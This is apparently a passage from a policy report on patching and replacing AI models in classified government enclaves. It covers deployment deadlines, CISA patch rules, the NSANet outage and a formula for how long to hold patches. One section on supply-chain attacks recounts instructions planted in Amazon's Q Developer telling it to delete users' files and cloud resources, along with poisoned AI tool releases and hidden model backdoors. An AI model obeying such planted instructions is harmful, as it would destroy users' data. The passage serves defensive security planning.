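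The courts complicated the timetable. Later in March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic with an injunction, but the designation under the second law stayed in force. Her final ruling in August went against the government but didn't require it to keep using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that nobody disputed that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. Some offices may have slowed down while the injunction was in force, but no public account gives a number.

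This was also a change of vendor, which is harder than moving to the next version from the same developer. Staff had to rewrite instructions, connect different software and test models whose mistakes they didn't know. But the order came from senior leaders, other suppliers were eager to take over, and Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A routine replacement without that pressure and help could easily take as long.

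The figure is a poor guide to retiring a model for security reasons. Nobody had found a flaw in Claude that made it dangerous to run for another day, so users could keep working with it until a replacement was ready. If testers discovered a backdoor, the operator could switch the model off in minutes, and the urgent problem would be finding something for analysts to use the next morning. Michael's policy of having several suppliers helps with that, but it adds more sets of weights to protect. In the earlier example, a fourth vendor adds 24 sets, or 6 if the department keeps only one version.

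Michael's 90 percent also measures how much work had moved, not whether anyone had deleted the old weights. Vincent's report doesn't mention what happened to the stored copies. Anthropic can't check, because it has no access to a model after delivery. Whoever deletes a version has to find the backups, container images, server caches and couriers' drives as well as the main copy. An operator who encrypted each version with a separate key can make most of these copies unreadable at once by destroying every copy of that version's key, but still has to wipe any server that cached the decrypted weights.

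## How fast should updates arrive?

A late update leaves flaws unfixed, but one installed too early may turn out to be faulty or malicious. American policy mostly addresses delays. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days, and civilian agencies must fix some flaws within three days, although the three-day rule doesn't cover classified networks.

### The 30-day target

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) set a target of being able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Secretary Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", and he told its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a delivery schedule with vendors that meets the target. He also made 30-day deployment a primary criterion for buying models, so a vendor that delivers slowly may lose the sale.

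Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from models that don't reliably do what people intend. He named testing and authorizations to operate among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

The strategy doesn't specify which network a model has to reach in 30 days. It calls for AI models at all classification levels, so the target presumably covers Secret and Top Secret networks too. A version built only for the government, such as Claude Gov, has no public release from which to count the 30 days. The inference server and the driver have no matching deadline, although a new model may need newer versions of both to run.

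NSPM-11 added a second deadline in June. According to Crowell & Moring, it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement so that they can adopt advanced models quickly. It is unclear whether the revised procedures repeat the 30-day figure.

### Deadlines for security patches

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets patch deadlines for civilian federal agencies. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for unclassified federal work, CISA issued its current rules in June 2026, and agencies must follow the new deadlines from 7 December. The deadline depends on whether the public can reach the system, whether CISA lists the flaw as exploited, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them total or partial control.

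The table shows the deadlines for systems that can't be reached from a public network, taken from CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*:

| On CISA's list of exploited flaws? | Can attackers automate the attack? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Either | 14 days |
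| No | Yes | Either | 60 days |
| No | No | Either | The next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

None of this is binding on classified networks. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) excludes national security systems and certain other systems that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies operate. The Pentagon sets its own deadlines, largely through US Cyber Command vulnerability alerts, which generally aren't public.

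The rules may still help enclaves indirectly. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules on the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. A provider whose Secret region closely copies its commercial region will then have fixes built and tested sooner, and will only need to transfer them to the Secret region.

If an enclave did adopt CISA's table, most flaws in its inference software would probably have long deadlines. The fix for the NVIDIA driver flaw described earlier could probably wait for the next major upgrade, because the flaw had no known attacks when it was recorded and an attacker needs an account on the machine to exploit it. That delay is reasonable for a server that only administrators can log in to, but too long for one on which dozens of data scientists run their own code. CISA's criteria include whether the public can reach a system but not how many insiders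 can, so an enclave needs to add that criterion itself.

The list of exploited flaws also depends on somebody noticing an attack. Most of the evidence comes from internet-connected systems, and a government that found an attack inside a classified network might not publish it. A flaw's absence from the list is therefore less reassuring for an enclave than for a public website.

The three-day deadline is also demanding because of the work that accompanies patching. CISA's guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, recommends saving the contents of memory before patching, because a restart erases them, and writing a report on any break-in within 72 hours. In an enclave, that memory may hold analysts' questions, so only cleared staff can examine it.

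### When an update reopens an authorization

A new authorization to operate can take months, so whether an update requires one often matters more than any deadline. Under NIST's guidance, which American agencies use as their starting point, this depends on whether the change is "significant", meaning likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. Examples include a new or upgraded operating system, application or hardware platform, and changes to network ports or to how the system processes information. The authorizing official decides whether a given change is significant, and can review just the parts that changed instead of starting again.

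A driver patch within the same series normally wouldn't meet this test, because it fixes code that the official has already accepted and opens no new connections. A new driver series that also brings a new CUDA version and a rebuilt inference server is closer to an upgraded application, and she may want to see test results first.

New weights fit the guidance badly because it was written for ordinary software. If an agency replaces a model with a successor that runs on the same server, answers the same users and has no access to tools, almost nothing has changed from a security official's point of view, even though every answer may be different. If the new model can also run commands and open files, the system has new powers over the network, and the official has good reason to review the authorization. The model's permissions are probably a better guide to whether a review is needed than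 its version number.

Hegseth's strategy also calls for faster "reciprocity", in which one official accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. Reciprocity suits models well because matching hashes prove that two enclaves have the same weights. The second official still has to assess the users, tools and data in her own enclave.

### How long models take to arrive

Few public records give both a commercial release date and a date of arrival on a government network. The table lists those that do, including several from earlier sections. The delays are approximate. "GovCloud" is Amazon's region for unclassified government work.

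| Model or service | Commercial release | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | GovCloud, November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Approved for controlled military data in GovCloud, June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Classified network at Los Alamos, by August 2025 | Up to 4.5 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | GovCloud, July 2025 | 5 months |
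| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Palantir's Level 6 platform, November 2024 | 8 months |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | August 2025 | Approved for controlled military data in GovCloud, June 2026 | 10 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, May 2024 | 14 months |
| DataSync, Amazon's file-transfer service | November 2018 | Amazon's Secret region, May 2025 | 6.5 years |

None of these arrived within 30 days, although only GPT-5.4 came out after Hegseth set the target. The classified deliveries mostly took longer than the GovCloud ones, but they are older and there are only a few of them, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to classification.

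Anybody could download the gpt-oss weights on the day of release, but the approval that AWS (2026) announced came ten months later, so access to the files did not cause the delay. DataSync, whose arrival AWS (2025) announced, took so long that priorities or weak demand probably explain the delay better than any technical obstacle.

The department's own timetable for ChatGPT also slipped. When it launched GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT would soon follow. By June, OpenAI expected a debut in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). On 2 July, new models were still at the planning stage (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok launched on 31 August, about eight weeks after the date OpenAI gave. Vincent (2026,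 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*) describes both as cleared for Impact Level 5, which is unclassified, so no classified boundary caused the delay.

Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model from an existing one, so a second version of ChatGPT should reach the portal faster than the first. The time it takes will also be a fairer test of the 30-day target.

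### The PHP patches

The best recent evidence about the speed of patching on a classified network comes from PHP, a programming language used mainly for websites. PHP isn't part of an inference server, but GPU driver patches could easily fail the same way PHP's did.

On about 20 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code without logging in. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On Monday 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited flaws and ordered civilian agencies to patch them by Thursday. By then, several experts had independently worked out how to exploit them, as Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*.

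The NSA's classified internal network, NSANet, began to fail on 17 November, and the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up", and officials ruled out a cyberattack (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The agency closed its Maryland headquarters to most employees on the first evening. It then staggered their arrival because logging in put the heaviest load on the recovering network (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). A source in the same article said that classified national security work continued without interruption.

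It isn't public which PHP patch the agency was installing. If it was the October one, the agency took about four weeks, compared with the three days that civilian agencies had. On 19 November, while NSANet was still recovering, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported new fixes, one of them needed because an October fix was incomplete. An enclave that had rushed the first patch through its gateway then had to repeat the process.

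### The update channel as a way in

The PHP patches were honest mistakes, but an attacker can also poison an update. Even an enclave that blocks every other route has to let updates in.

In the best-known case, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the build process for Orion, network-monitoring software made by SolarWinds. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly signed and shipped updates that contained a back door. About 18,000 customers installed them, including several federal agencies. The malware stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, which helped it pass tests. The security company FireEye discovered it in December, about nine months after the first compromised update.

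Poisoned releases of AI software in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been discovered much faster. In July 2025 an outsider planted instructions in Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. A mistake in the code apparently kept the instructions from working, and Amazon learned of the problem about six days after publishing the release. That September a connector that lets AI assistants send email began copying every message to an outside address. A security company exposed it after about a week.

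In February 2026 someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a version of the coding agent Cline that secretly installed another agent. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. In March attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. PyPI, the main download site for Python software, blocked them within hours. LiteLLM passes requests to AI models. It is the closest of the four to inference software, and an enclave could well run it in front of its inference servers. The attackers apparently got in through a poisoned release of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Teams that prepare updates for enclaves also use scanners like this.

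These cases are good evidence that waiting a few days would avoid many attacks on popular open-source packages, because automated scanners and thousands of users examine new releases as soon as they appear. The cases are weaker evidence about rarely used software or a careful attack on one government, since nobody can count the poisoned releases that remain undiscovered.

Malware that steals passwords is also less dangerous in an enclave because it usually can't send them out, but instructions to delete files would work as well there as anywhere else.

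### How long to hold a patch

The trade-off can be put into a simple formula. Suppose an enclave receives a patch and waits *h* days before installing it. The expected loss is

q·C_p·exp(−h/τ) + λ·h·C_e

The first term is the risk from the patch itself, where q is the chance that somebody has poisoned it, C_p is the loss if the enclave installs a poisoned patch, and τ is the typical time until someone discovers the poisoning. This risk falls as the enclave waits, because somebody else is more likely to find the problem first. The second term is the risk from the flaw it fixes, where λ is the chance per day that an attacker exploits the flaw and C_e is the resulting loss.

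Waiting one more day is worthwhile as long as it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. The two effects balance at

h = τ·ln(q·C_p / (λ·τ·C_e))

If this is negative, the enclave should install the patch at once.

**An illustration with invented inputs.** Suppose one patch in 1,000 is poisoned (q = 0.001), discovery typically takes five days (τ = 5), and either kind of attack would cost the same, say 10,000 points. The table gives the expected loss in points for a flaw that attackers rarely exploit and for one they exploit ten times as often:

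| Days held | Rarely exploited (λ = 0.0001) | More often exploited (λ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3.5 | 8.5 | 40.0 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 72.5 |
| 14 | 14.6 | 140.6 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 300.0 |

For the rarely exploited flaw, the best wait is about 3.5 days, but it reduces the expected loss by only 15 percent. Holding the patch slightly too long does little harm, since waiting eight days is no worse than installing it immediately, but waiting a month triples the expected loss. For the other flaw, every day of waiting increases the loss, and even a short delay does serious harm.

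Nobody knows the real values for an enclave, but the formula helps show which ones matter. If discovery takes about six hours, as in the fastest cases above, the best wait for the first flaw falls to about 22 hours. If it takes nine months, as with SolarWinds, the best wait is zero, because a few more days would hardly improve the chance of discovery. A holding period protects against clumsy attacks on popular software, but enclaves need other defences against patient attacks.

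The formula also treats the daily chance of attack as constant, although it usually rises once researchers publish a working method of attack. It leaves out accidental faults like the one that took down NSANet. Accounting for such faults would favour a slightly longer wait if other users are likely to report them.

Updates already take longer than 3.5 days to reach most enclaves, even though nobody intends the delay. For example, the Linux image in Google's version 1.15.3 was apparently 71 days old at release, so anyone who had poisoned it would have risked discovery for ten weeks before it reached a customer. Adding a deliberate hold would bring almost no benefit.

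But the delay protects an enclave only if its administrator hears about the discovery. If a courier collects a package on Monday and the publisher withdraws it on Tuesday, the administrator may unknowingly install it on Friday, when its signature is still valid. Someone on the low side should check for a withdrawal notice just before the installation and tell the administrator, perhaps by telephone. This takes a few minutes and probably adds more safety than waiting another week.

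### Separate schedules for patches and models

A single deadline for every update would be too slow for some and too fast for others, so it makes sense to have three.

A patch is urgent if it fixes a flaw that attackers already exploit, or one that would let an ordinary user of the enclave take control of a server. Administrators should restrict access to the vulnerable function on the first day, which they can often do without importing anything. CISA's three days is a fair target for installing the patch in a cloud region with a fast gateway, but an enclave that depends on couriers will probably need closer to 14 days. Neither the cloud region nor the enclave should add a holding period.

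The NSANet outage is a serious argument against this schedule. A hurried patch disrupted the whole agency for three days, and no public evidence suggests that an attacker had used the PHP flaws against it. A three-day deadline still leaves enough time to test a patch on one machine and check that it restarts. The tighter the deadline, the more important it is to run that test and have the old version ready. If the test fails, the owner is better off keeping the vulnerable function restricted than installing the patch anyway.

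Routine patches can go in a monthly bundle, which gives gateway staff and testers a predictable amount of work. When the enclave installs the bundle, no fix in it should be more than 60 days old, which is the longest fixed period in CISA's table. Google's 71-day-old image would have exceeded that limit on the day of its release, so an agency would have to write the limit into its vendor contract as well as its own procedures.

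A monthly schedule will delay a few urgent patches, because nobody can reliably tell which ones are routine. The PHP flaws were under attack before a patch existed, and an AI model can now turn some ordinary patches into working attacks within hours. But treating every patch as urgent would take time from the few people who test the dangerous ones, and even connected organisations don't manage it. They fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the 38 percent they fixed the year before, according to Verizon figures cited by the security company Tenable. It is more practical to have someone check the waiting patches against new attack reports every day and send any that have become urgent immediately.

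New weights need a different schedule because waiting does less to make them safe. A few days of other people's use may reveal a broken chat template but won't expose a hidden backdoor. Thirty days is a good target for getting a new model into the enclave and letting testers and volunteers use it. Even a slow gateway can carry a terabyte in less than a week, which leaves most of that time for evaluation. Thirty days is too soon to move everybody to the new model, especially where staff have checked a database or a report format against the old one. Hegseth's call for a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days seems to leave room for moving everybody later.

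The hardest problem with even this modest version is that there may be too few testers. With several vendors each releasing a model every few months, testers could have a new one to assess every two or three weeks. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a GAO review's finding that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. That office doesn't necessarily test each new model, but the shortage suggests that the department set its target faster than it hired people to check the results.

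An agency in that position should skip some releases. It loses little by evaluating only every second version from each vendor, unless the current version has a serious fault. Waiving the tests would save about as much time, and the Barrier Removal Board may have the authority to waive them, but users would then be the first to find out what the new model gets wrong.
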